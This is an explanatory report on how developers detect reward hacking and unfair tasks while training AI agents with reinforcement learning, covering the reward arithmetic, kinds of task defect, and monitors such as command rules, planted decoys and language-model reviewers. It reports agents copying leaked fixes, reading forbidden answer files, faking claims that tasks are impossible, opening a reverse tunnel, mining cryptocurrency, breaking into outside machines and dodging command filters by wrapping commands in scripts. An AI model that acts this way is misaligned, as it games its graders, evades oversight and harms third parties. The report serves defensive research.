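# Catching and fixing reward hacks and unfair tasks while AI agents are still being trained on them

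## How agents are trained on graded tasks, and where an error can be caught

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and training software adjusts the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to turn a model that writes text into an agent, which works through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, trace the current wave of this training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Developers have since added office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets, and an industry now builds training tasks for these developers.

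A training run produces far too many attempts for people to read, so they are graded automatically, and training adjusts the model based on the grades. If an agent can earn a good grade by cheating, training will tend to make it cheat more. If a defect in the task blocks every honest attempt, the agent either learns nothing from the task or is rewarded for getting around the defect. Developers look for both faults before training starts, but some appear only once agents are working on the tasks, so developers have begun to monitor attempts as they run.

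### One training step

The environment is everything the agent encounters in a task: the instructions, the tools, the files, the grader, and the sandbox, which is an isolated computer where the agent's commands run. In a typical coding task, a user might have reported that a software library for computing dates gives the wrong weekday after 29 February. The environment contains the library's code from before the maintainers fixed the bug, the user's report, and a set of tests. In tasks of this type, some tests fail at the start and should pass after the repair, while others already pass and should keep passing.

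The model in training, called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next action, attempts this task several times. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final grade, is a rollout, and its full record is a trajectory. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that supplies sandboxes for production training, sets out the steps. The trainer creates a sandbox from a stored image of the task. The agent runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts its code changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there. In this example, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

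Some developers run the tests in the same sandbox where the agent has been working, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe. This can make cheating easier, because everything the agent changed in the sandbox is still there when the tests start. A separate, clean grading sandbox receives only the agent's patch.

Under the Rufus-Air recipe, a rollout ends when the model gives a final answer without calling another tool, exhausts its budget of steps or tool calls, or reaches the limit on the text it can generate or hold, or when the software fails. *Li²SAO* (2026) limits each rollout on coding tasks to 300 turns and 3,600 seconds, with 256 sandboxes open at once. Its training runs, which were a research experiment, made 200 updates from 256 rollouts each, or about 51,000 rollouts in all.

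To turn rewards into an update, the Sandman system uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *R³L* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). GRPO needs no second model to predict how well an attempt ought to go. It compares the rollouts of one task, the group, with each other. Rollout *i*, with reward *r_i*, receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

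Suppose the group has eight rollouts and three pass the tests. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The update makes the actions in the three passing rollouts more likely and those in the other five less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Each rollout gets only one reward, at the end, and as *Dr. MAS* (2026) explains, the resulting advantage applies to every output that contributed to the trajectory, including idle steps.

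If all eight rollouts had passed, or all eight had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the group. So the people who spoke to Barber and Denain want tasks that the model solves at least occasionally, which they put at a pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

In two of the three passes, the agent traced the fault to the leap-year rule and corrected it. In the third, it searched the repository's version history, found the maintainers' later fix and pasted it in. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) lists this among the hacks that its developers saw during coding training, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes leaked solutions as a recurring failure in repository repair. All three rollouts have a reward of 1, and the formula uses only rewards, so the hacked pass gets the same +1.29 as the two honest ones.

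The hack also changes the values that the other rollouts receive. If the grader had given the pasted fix a 0, the mean would have been 0.25, the two honest passes would have received +1.73 each, and the failing rollouts −0.58 each. Because the third rollout passed, training reinforces the honest repairs less and penalises the honest failures more.

Developers have found reward hacks in their training records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI reviewed earlier training in its technical report on the incident. During that training, one agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It used a flaw in the setup to reach the hidden original, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

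### Reward hacks and unfair tasks

A reward hack is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the task's designers intended. An unfair task has defects that keep an honest, competent attempt from earning the reward it deserves. In one clear example from OpenAI's report, the agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make its update time show a specified hour, but the interface had no function for setting the time.

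| | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest, competent attempt** | Sound pass: the agent repairs the date function and the tests pass | Unfair task: the agent repairs the date function, but a test demands something that the bug report never mentioned |
| **Dishonest attempt** | Reward hack: the agent pastes in the published fix and the tests pass | Failed hack: the agent searches for the fix, finds none, and the tests fail |

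Carelessly built tasks can produce both errors. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open-source agent model named ROME, attributes false passes and false failures to brittle tests, ambiguous instructions and incomplete checks, and warns that an agent will learn to exploit such weaknesses instead of solving the task. Unfair tasks also encourage hacking, because when no honest attempt can pass, only the rollouts that hack have a positive advantage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that environments where cheating is possible, or is the only way to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in its models.

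A failed hack is worth detecting even though it earns the same −0.77 in the table as an honest failure, because the next attempt may succeed. *hacktrace* (2026) argues that a monitor should learn to recognise an attempted shortcut whether or not it works.

Some behaviour doesn't fit well in any cell. An agent may write an incorrect repair without trying to cheat and pass because the tests are weak. OpenAI also points out that a hidden shortcut is sometimes what we would want an intelligent agent to find, so the boundary between a hack and a legitimate solution is hard to draw during training.

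### Five moments at which to catch an error

Developers can catch a hack or a broken task before training, during a rollout, after the rollout but before the update, between updates, or after the run. They generally lose more the later they catch it.

Catching an error before training wastes only the work that went into making the task. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, who also cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend around $2,400 on computation for each task during training. On those figures, throwing a bad task away is usually cheaper than training on it. The ROME team runs a known solution through each environment to confirm that the task is solvable, and has an independent model look for ways to pass the tests without meeting the objective. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on agents that work at the command line, describes deleting the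 version history from tasks that don't need it, which would have prevented the hack in the date library.

Such a review finds only the weaknesses that someone thinks to look for. The MiMo developers had an agent try known hacking routes and search for new ones, and each round of checks exposed more weaknesses. Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

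If a monitor catches the hack during the rollout, the developer loses the computation already spent on that attempt, and the group is one rollout short, but the harmful action may never take place. The IQuest-Q1 developers intercept some tool calls before they run, using blocking rules they wrote based on hacks they had already seen. For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempt to break out of the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has since put a modified version into its higher-risk training environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute that the monitoring covers. Each false alarm that ends a rollout also wastes an honest attempt. These are the companies' own descriptions of systems that were only weeks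 old at the time, and they do not establish how many hacks the systems catch.

Once the rollout has finished, a reviewer can judge it on better evidence because the complete trajectory is available. IQuest-Q1's developers audit trajectories with fixed rules and a language model, and exclude confirmed hacks from training. By then it is too late to save compute on the rollout or prevent what the agent did, but the policy has not yet learned from the trajectory.

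This interval can be short. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the slowest rollout before it updates the model, which leaves time to inspect the rollouts that finished early. In asynchronous training, it updates from finished groups while other rollouts continue, which is much faster. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports seven asynchronous updates in 7.5 hours against three synchronous ones, or 1.0 hour per update against 1.9 after a correction for differences in computing speed. An audit that can't keep up with this pace either delays the update or lets the model train on the hack.

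When a developer catches an error between updates, the policy has already changed. The developer can quarantine the environment, which means taking it out of the training mix until someone has repaired and rechecked it, but this does not remove what the policy learned there. To undo that learning, the developer has to return to a checkpoint, a saved earlier state of the model, and discard all the training since then, including the useful part. Anthropic discarded three days of a run this way in February 2026.

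Asynchronous training adds a further complication because one rollout can span several versions of the policy. Li²SAO updates the model's weights between steps of a rollout, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes rollouts that pause and resume across updates. A habit reinforced by one finished group of rollouts can therefore appear partway through others that began before the update. The ROME team discards rollouts that are more than a set number of versions old, which protects the accuracy of training but doesn't check for reward hacking.

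If cheating is caught only after the run, the model has already learned it, and the developer must retrain the model, shelve it or try to correct it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a case. From May 2026, agents in training runs for several research models found ways to exchange messages through an internal software server and to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. OpenAI reviewed the trajectories systematically only after the break-in at Hugging Face. It then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed other training runs. The damage can also extend beyond the tasks on which the agent learned to cheat, as Anthropic found when it deliberately trained a model on hackable environments.

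### Why more now depends on the rollout itself

When a rollout was one written answer to a mathematics problem, it made little difference whether a developer rejected a hack during the attempt or just after it, because the answer took little time and affected nothing outside the conversation. Agents' rollouts take longer and can affect things outside the conversation, so the timing matters more.

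In late 2025, *Let It Flow* reported that the rollout stage in agent training can take up to hundreds of seconds, and cited earlier findings that rollouts account for roughly 70% of the cost of this kind of training. The Li²SAO limit of an hour is several times longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes actions that unfold over hours, days or even weeks. But it covers internal use of a model built for long tasks, so it is better evidence that tasks are getting longer than of how long a typical training rollout lasts. The longer the rollout, the more computation a developer wastes by letting a hacked one run to its end, and the longer it holds a place that an honest attempt could have used.

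The stronger reason is that an agent can do harm while it is being trained. Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the ROME team to a burst of policy violations from its training servers: probes of the internal network and traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring across runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, they matched rollouts in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one rollout, the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection that gives an outside machine a way in. In others, it had diverted processors to mining, though its task instructions called for none of this.

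According to *Let It Flow*, the first sign appeared in the security logs, not the training curves. The advantage formula would lead one to expect this, because a grader that runs tests on a patch measures only the patch. An agent could open a tunnel, repair the date library and still receive its +1.29. Filtering out that rollout before the update would have kept the policy from learning the behaviour, but it would not have stopped the agent from opening the tunnel.

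## Unfair tasks, and how they lead agents to cheat

An unfair task can leave cheating as the only way to earn a reward, so developers who want fewer reward hacks also have to find the tasks that lead to them.

### Five kinds of defect

Some tasks have no solution, like the social media post whose update time the agent could not set. Others become impossible partway through a rollout. Anthropic gives an example in its assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to outside systems during security tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The model accidentally gave the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, so it could no longer reach the target or complete the task.

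In other tasks, the tests check for something that isn't in the instructions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. The maintainers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had addressed three separate issues in one function with a single change. The task describes only one of these issues, but its tests cover all three, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

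Tests can also reject correct answers to a fully described problem. In a task for the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the maintainers happened to choose and the instructions never mention. A correct repair without a function of that name fails with an import error. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks from a newer benchmark, describes tests that require a wrong answer. The maintainers of a program called flipt had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the task kept the tests from before they corrected this. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. Correct code returns "true", but the test expects "false".

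Broken tools and stale data mislead an agent earlier, while it is still working. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W draws on her experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. In one example, a sales agent consults a simulated customer database that returns minutes-old records when under load. The agent makes a sensible decision based on the wrong information, gets a low reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, a tool silently returns a default value when a request takes too long, so the agent never learns to retry.

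Finally, the rollouts in one group may run under unequal conditions. Auriel W has seen environments that crash under light load, and others that carry leftover files or settings from one rollout into the next. The GRPO formula compares rollouts as though they had all attempted the same task, so these differences distort the advantages. Suppose four of eight agents repair the date library correctly. Each should receive an advantage of +1.00. If one of the four lands on an overloaded machine and its tests time out, the other three receive +1.29 and the fourth receives −0.77, so training discourages a correct repair.

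### Why an unfair task rewards cheating

Suppose the tests for the date library require a function name that the bug report never mentions. Seven of eight agents fix the bug honestly, but all seven fail the tests. The eighth copies the maintainers' fix from the version history and passes because that code contains the required name.

The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The cheat receives (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each honest attempt receives (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. When two honest repairs passed alongside the same hack, all three received +1.29. The unfair test roughly doubles the reinforcement of the hack and slightly penalizes honest work instead of rewarding it.

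If a share *p* of the group passes, the formula simplifies to

A_pass = √((1 − p) / p) and A_fail = −√(p / (1 − p))

so a rare cheat gets the strongest push. A single cheat among 64 rollouts receives +7.94. As the habit spreads, the push on each instance weakens, to +1.00 when half the group cheats and to zero when everyone does. By that stage nothing in the task's pass rate distinguishes it from one that the agent has mastered honestly.

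This calculation assumes that at least one rollout tries a cheat that works. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) offers some evidence on how quickly a policy takes up a cheat when the honest reward is out of reach. The company, which provides infrastructure for training models, had a small language model write short texts under explicit rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. It also paid a hidden bonus for an unrelated word such as "silver", which the prompt never asked for. The total reward was

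combined = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden

where *visible* is the score on the rules, *hidden* is the bonus and *w* is its weight. The company then changed how hard the visible score was to earn and counted the training steps until half the texts contained the hidden word.

| How the rules counted | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules had to hold at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
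| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 rising to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model couldn't do the visible task, taking half as many steps as on the moderately difficult task. Prime Intellect explains that the visible score and the bonus compete, so gains in the visible score dominate the update when the model can make them, and otherwise only the bonus is left to learn. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made the problem worse because it capped the visible score, and the model pursued the bonus instead.

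In a related experiment with stories about a forest, the company gave the bonus for words the model rarely used. "Tuesday" appeared in only 0.16% of stories at the start and in 47.7% after 100 steps. A hack that the policy almost never tries may therefore still become common if training runs long enough.

These experiments were very small, with a one-billion-parameter model and runs of 100 steps, and the company reports one figure per setting with no spread across repeated runs. The cheat only required including an extra word in the text, whereas a coding agent has to discover a working exploit. The results for easy tasks probably carry over least to agents, because the bonus was added on top of a full visible score. When a grader only checks whether the tests pass, cheating on an easy task earns no more than passing honestly. The result for the unreachable task is more relevant to agents,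 because the advantage formula predicts the same effect for them.

Anthropic also thinks that hackable and impossible environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, but its main experiment supports this better for hackable environments. Anthropic chose 80 environments for the experiment that agents had hacked or reviewers had found hackable, and did not test impossible ones separately.

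The training of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, provides more direct evidence on unsolvable tasks. Some tasks required the model to operate simulated websites and applications, and flaws in some of them made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried to finish anyway by fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords, and bypassing logins and warnings. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, Anthropic found reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. At that rate, a run of 51,000 rollouts would contain about 13 such episodes. The count leaves out any such acts that the model did not excuse in its reasoning.

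In the families of tasks that Anthropic sampled, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it. This suggests that these acts seldom earned a reward, although Anthropic has also fixed or removed many of the environments, which may have contributed to the fall. So a broken task does not always teach the policy to cheat, but it gives the policy repeated chances to try, and the advantage formula reinforces the attempts that work.

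An impossible task can also be fair, if the grader rewards the agent for stopping. Anthropic builds some training tasks this way. It adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then rewards only the rollouts that accept failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through the run and added a broader set of alignment tasks, including impossible ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more self-serving reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Because the added set also included other kinds of alignment training, the full difference can't be attributed to the impossible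 tasks.

### How common unfair tasks are

The most detailed public counts of unfair tasks come from two coding benchmarks. As in the date library example, the tests in these benchmarks come from the maintainers' own changes. Public training sets such as R2E-Gym also draw on the history of real projects, so they probably have similar defects, though not necessarily at the same rate.

OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material defects in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked functions that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults.

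The 59.4% figure applies to problems that a strong model struggled with, not to the whole benchmark. If all the unaudited problems were sound, the 82 defective ones would make up 16% of the 500. Even this minimum is notable, because three experts had reviewed every candidate problem in 2024 to remove such defects. For developers who train agents, the figure for the hard subset may be more useful, since it suggests that defects are concentrated among the tasks a policy keeps failing.

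OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

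Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any defects in the other 445. But "broken" also includes tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, which makes them hackable rather than unfair. Lenient tests were the problem the engineers reported most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Without those tasks, the share of mainly unfair tasks is around a quarter in both reviews.

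Yet the best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If a quarter of the tasks are unfair, these models must have passed some that a competent agent should fail when given only the instructions. One likely explanation is that the models remembered details from their training data. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. In training, such a pass would earn the full reward and make the unfair task look fair.

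Later repairs suggest that 30% may be too low for all defects combined. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro later repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, about two thirds. That total does not separate unfair tasks from lenient ones, and neither does Anthropic's spring review of its production environments, which flagged over 10%.

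### Signs that appear during a rollout

A broken tool tends to return the same error repeatedly, whereas an agent that has made its own mistake usually changes the command and gets a different result. If the same call keeps producing the same error across most rollouts of the group, the environment is probably at fault. Auriel W advises developers to classify bad rollouts as failures of the model or failures of the environment, and to fix the environment first when the environment's share exceeds 5%. Her threshold is a rule of thumb from practice, and it depends on visible errors, which stale records and silent default values do not produce.

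An agent may also state that the task is impossible, or try to end it. The early Opus 4.6 model did both. When it realised that it had cut off its own target, it tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in the evaluation software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other routes to the target, found an open internet connection, and broke into an outside party's machine. There it collected credentials and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used up its text budget. The first attempt to abort came before the break-in, so a working abort command, or an alert to a person, could have prevented it.

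That was a single evaluation, and the model was right that it could no longer solve the task. Agents also claim this when it is false. During the training of Mythos 5, Anthropic's classifier flagged self-serving reasoning in 1.7% to 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage. In 18.6% of the flagged episodes, the model had made up an excuse to give up. If 2% of episodes are flagged, that is about 0.4% of all episodes. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible anyway. If a grader rewarded every claim of impossibility, the policy would learn to make more of them. A developer can more safely treat the claim as a reason to inspect the task, and leave the grade unchanged until someone has done so.

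The absence of a complaint from an agent is also weak evidence that a task is fair. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tests nine language models on tasks from four existing collections and finds that they have limited ability to recognise an infeasible task. An agent may keep reasoning and calling tools long after success has become impossible, which wastes computation and gives a monitor no complaint to detect.

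The remaining sign is a group in which no rollout passes. Checking for this requires no judgment about what the agent wrote, but it is weak evidence because a hard, solvable task can also produce such a group. If each honest attempt at a solvable task has a 1% chance of passing, the probability of 64 straight failures is 0.99^64, or 53%. At a pass rate of 5%, it is 0.95^64, or 3.8%. Many developers want tasks with pass rates in the range where this test is least informative. Some of them told Barber and Denain that 2% was a useful minimum, and at that rate 64 straight failures happen 27% of the time. Groups of eight are too small for this test, because even at a 5% pass rate two thirds of them contain no pass.

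How strongly a run of failures suggests that a task is impossible also depends on the other tasks in the mix. Suppose one task in ten is impossible and the rest have a pass rate of 5%. After 64 failures, the probability that a given task is impossible rises from 10% to 75%. If the rest have a pass rate of 1%, it rises only to 17%. At that pass rate, the same policy would need about 300 attempts before the chance of failing them all fell below 5%. A single successful cheat also ends the run of failures, so a developer who relies on such runs can miss an impossible task just when it has begun to reward cheating.

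### Separating hard tasks from impossible ones

Even many failed attempts don't prove that a task is unsolvable, but one honest success shows that it can be solved. Developers can produce that success themselves by running a reference solution, such as the maintainers' original repair, as the ROME team does. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that face an offline target or an impossible task often look for other ways to finish.

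This check catches missing functions, dead servers and tests that no code can pass, but not tests that are too strict. The maintainers' fix for Pylint contains a function named `get_annotation`, and their change to SymPy deals with all three issues, so both reference solutions pass the tests that reject honest work. The check proves that one answer can earn the reward, but not that an agent could arrive at an acceptable answer from the instructions.

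The reference solution can also be wrong. Of the 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Rajan selected, one had a reference repair that failed in his test setup, which might mean that the task was broken or only that the setup didn't match. In another public collection of agents' repairs, he found 15 harmless cases in which the agent followed the written issue more closely than the reference did. Running the reference to check that a task is fair can also make cheating possible. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that building a project with the reference repair in place may create files that reveal the solution. A developer can avoid this by running the check in a copy of the environment and deleting the copy afterwards.

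To find overly strict tests, someone has to compare them with the instructions. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its reviewing agents both the task and the project's code, because nearby code and the project's conventions often clarify an instruction that looks ambiguous. The agents could also run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. Their findings about what was wrong with a task overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases, so a substantial minority of verdicts depended on who was reviewing. Human reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some correct flags from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

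Proving that a task is impossible is harder still. Disabling a tool doesn't guarantee it, because the agent may reach the goal with a different tool or strategy, as *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* points out, so people still have to check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering coding tasks so that the tests conflict with the written specification, which means that any pass must violate the specification. *The Troy Moment* (2026) uses seven of these tasks to study what agents do when they cannot pass honestly, and one of its prompts tells the agent to stop if it finds a flawed test. Developers could use such tasks to measure how often the live signs appear when a task really is impossible, and hard tasks with known solutions to measure false alarms. The results would probably overstate how well the monitor works, because a planted contradiction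 may be easier for an agent to notice than an unstated function name.

A single check before training will not reveal defects that depend on load. A reference solution may pass every time on an idle machine but time out when hundreds of sandboxes are open. Auriel W recommends testing an environment at the request volume it will have to handle. Even then, a database can start returning stale records on the second day of a run, and the first evidence will be in the rollouts.

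## What detectors look at during a rollout

A run with hundreds of open sandboxes produces this evidence faster than people can read it, so developers have software check it first. A detector can match the agent's actions against fixed rules, monitor a deliberately planted weakness, have a language model read the record, or read the numbers the policy computes as it generates output. These methods differ in speed and price, and each misses hacks that another would catch.

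### Rules on commands, files and network traffic

The cheating agent had to run a command such as `git log --all` to find the maintainers' fix for the date library. This command lists every recorded change, including those made after the bug report. A rule can stop it before it runs. The rule checks a command, file path or network address against a list of patterns and returns a yes or no almost instantly, using almost no compute.

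The *IQuest-Q1* report, from October 2026, describes such checks for several types of task. For repository repair, the developers use hooks in three common coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) to block attempts to retrieve an existing solution. Hooks are small programs that run when the agent calls a tool. On command-line tasks that need their version history, the developers check each command before it runs. They also restrict network access but allow the packages that a task legitimately needs. For ProgramBench, where the agent gets only a compiled program and its documentation, they build a fresh container without the original repository, so there is no source code to guard.

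When a rule blocks a command, the agent receives an explicit message and can continue without the forbidden access, so a false alarm makes it lose only one command rather than the whole rollout. But IQuest-Q1 does not report how many hacks its rules stop or how many honest commands they block.

*SWE-Master* (2026), another training recipe for coding agents, also returns a warning when the agent tries to retrieve the published fix. Without this restriction, the trained model's score fell slightly, from 61.4 to 58.4. Its developers explain that the model was not skilled enough at this kind of cheating for it to work better than ordinary problem solving. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model can learn the skill. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model was trained without a countermeasure, and the share of rollouts in which it looked past the task's starting point in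 the version history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This behavior added 0.30 to the mean reward.

Rules can raise false alarms because honest agents use the same commands as cheating ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the git commands that agents use to reach a later fix and notes that these commands are common in ordinary work. An engineer may run `git log` to learn when a bug first appeared, and a rule against all use of the command would penalise that engineer. A better rule depends on what the command reaches. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes scanning complete trajectories for downloads of patches, copies of the target repository and the exact identifier of the fix. Rules this specific raise fewer false alarms, but someone has to know beforehand where the answer is.

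Agents also find routes to the solution that nobody listed. *AuraForge* (2026) reports 5,174 runs by 26 combinations of agent and model. The agents had access to the repository's history and the network, but the prompt forbade them to retrieve the reference solution. They retrieved it anyway in 16% of the runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs. Most used the version history, but some found a copy of the finished package among the Python packages on the machine, including those belonging to the agent's own software. Rules that cover only git and the network would miss these copies.

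The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in 2025 when it reviewed its own evaluations. It had given agents internet access so they could install the packages they needed. OpenAI's o3 used the package installer to fetch the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, then read the corrected code.

How easily an agent can evade a rule also depends on how the developer enforces it. AuraForge's developers block internet access by checking commands, but an agent can get around this type of check by putting the forbidden command inside a script. *MiMo-V2.6* describes cutting off the network at the container level, which works however the agent issues the command. Rules on network traffic can also catch behaviour that no one anticipated. A firewall exposed the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining, although it had no access to the agent's reasoning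 and its operators had not set it up to look for reward hacks.

### Weaknesses planted on purpose

A developer who plants a weakness knows exactly what using it looks like, so the detector doesn't have to interpret the agent's behaviour. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, applied this idea to TextArena, a collection of text games. They put a layer of software between the agent and the game, which gives the agent a mock file system and passes on every action. For each planted hack *h*, the software computes

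h(observation, action) = 1 if the action uses the hack, and 0 otherwise.

The Hack-Verifiable TextArena benchmark has 21 games and four kinds of hack. In the 13 single-player games, a hidden file holds the solution, such as the secret word in Wordle. Five of these games also have a bug in their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player can put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

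Twelve models played each game in five sessions of three rounds, and a session counted as hacked if the model used any planted weakness. Models hacked 17.2% of sessions on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited the bugs most often (34.8%), followed by the opponent's instructions (17.5%) and the hidden solutions (12.7%). They inserted text for the opponent in 3.8% of sessions. In separate tests on three of the games, most models hacked more as the games became harder.

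*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extends the method to 89 command-line tasks. It adds an `admin/` folder to each task, containing the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what these files are for. File watchers, a standard operating system feature, log every attempt to read or change the planted files as it happens. The grader collects the log only after the agent has finished, but a developer could use the same signal to trigger a live alert.

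Five agents attempted the tasks under prompts with increasingly specific warnings. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Explicit ban on reading `admin/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
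| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

These figures show exactly how often agents accessed the files, but not why. The note in the folder, as Roth and colleagues print it, describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The first column is therefore best read as the rate at which agents use an answer they happen to find, and the last column is better evidence of rule-breaking.

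The method's larger weakness is that it misses every hack the developer did not plant. An agent that pastes in a fix from the version history and never opens `admin/` counts as honest, so the rates are a lower bound. Behaviour around one decoy also does not predict behaviour elsewhere. Four of these models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in another benchmark, EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked the most on the terminal tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench.

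Planting a file takes little work because a script can convert any task in the right format, while planting a bug in the rules takes separate work for each game. Both benchmarks test finished models, and Roth and colleagues leave using decoys in training to future work. A developer who trained with decoys would have to deny the reward to every rollout that used one. Otherwise the decoy would be another shortcut to exploit, and the advantage formula would strongly reinforce its use on tasks that no honest attempt can pass.

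### Language models that read the record

A language-model monitor can look for hacks that nobody planted or listed. It receives the task description, the agent's commands and their results, often the agent's reasoning, and a description of what counts as cheating. It returns a verdict or a score, and can also identify the offending step. In HackBench, part of *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), every command in a long research task has a number, and the monitor must return the numbers of the commands that carried out the hack. In the date library example, such a monitor could in principle distinguish an agent that read the history to understand the bug from one that copied the fix.

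A test published in April 2026 measured how much such a monitor depends on the agent's written reasoning.

 

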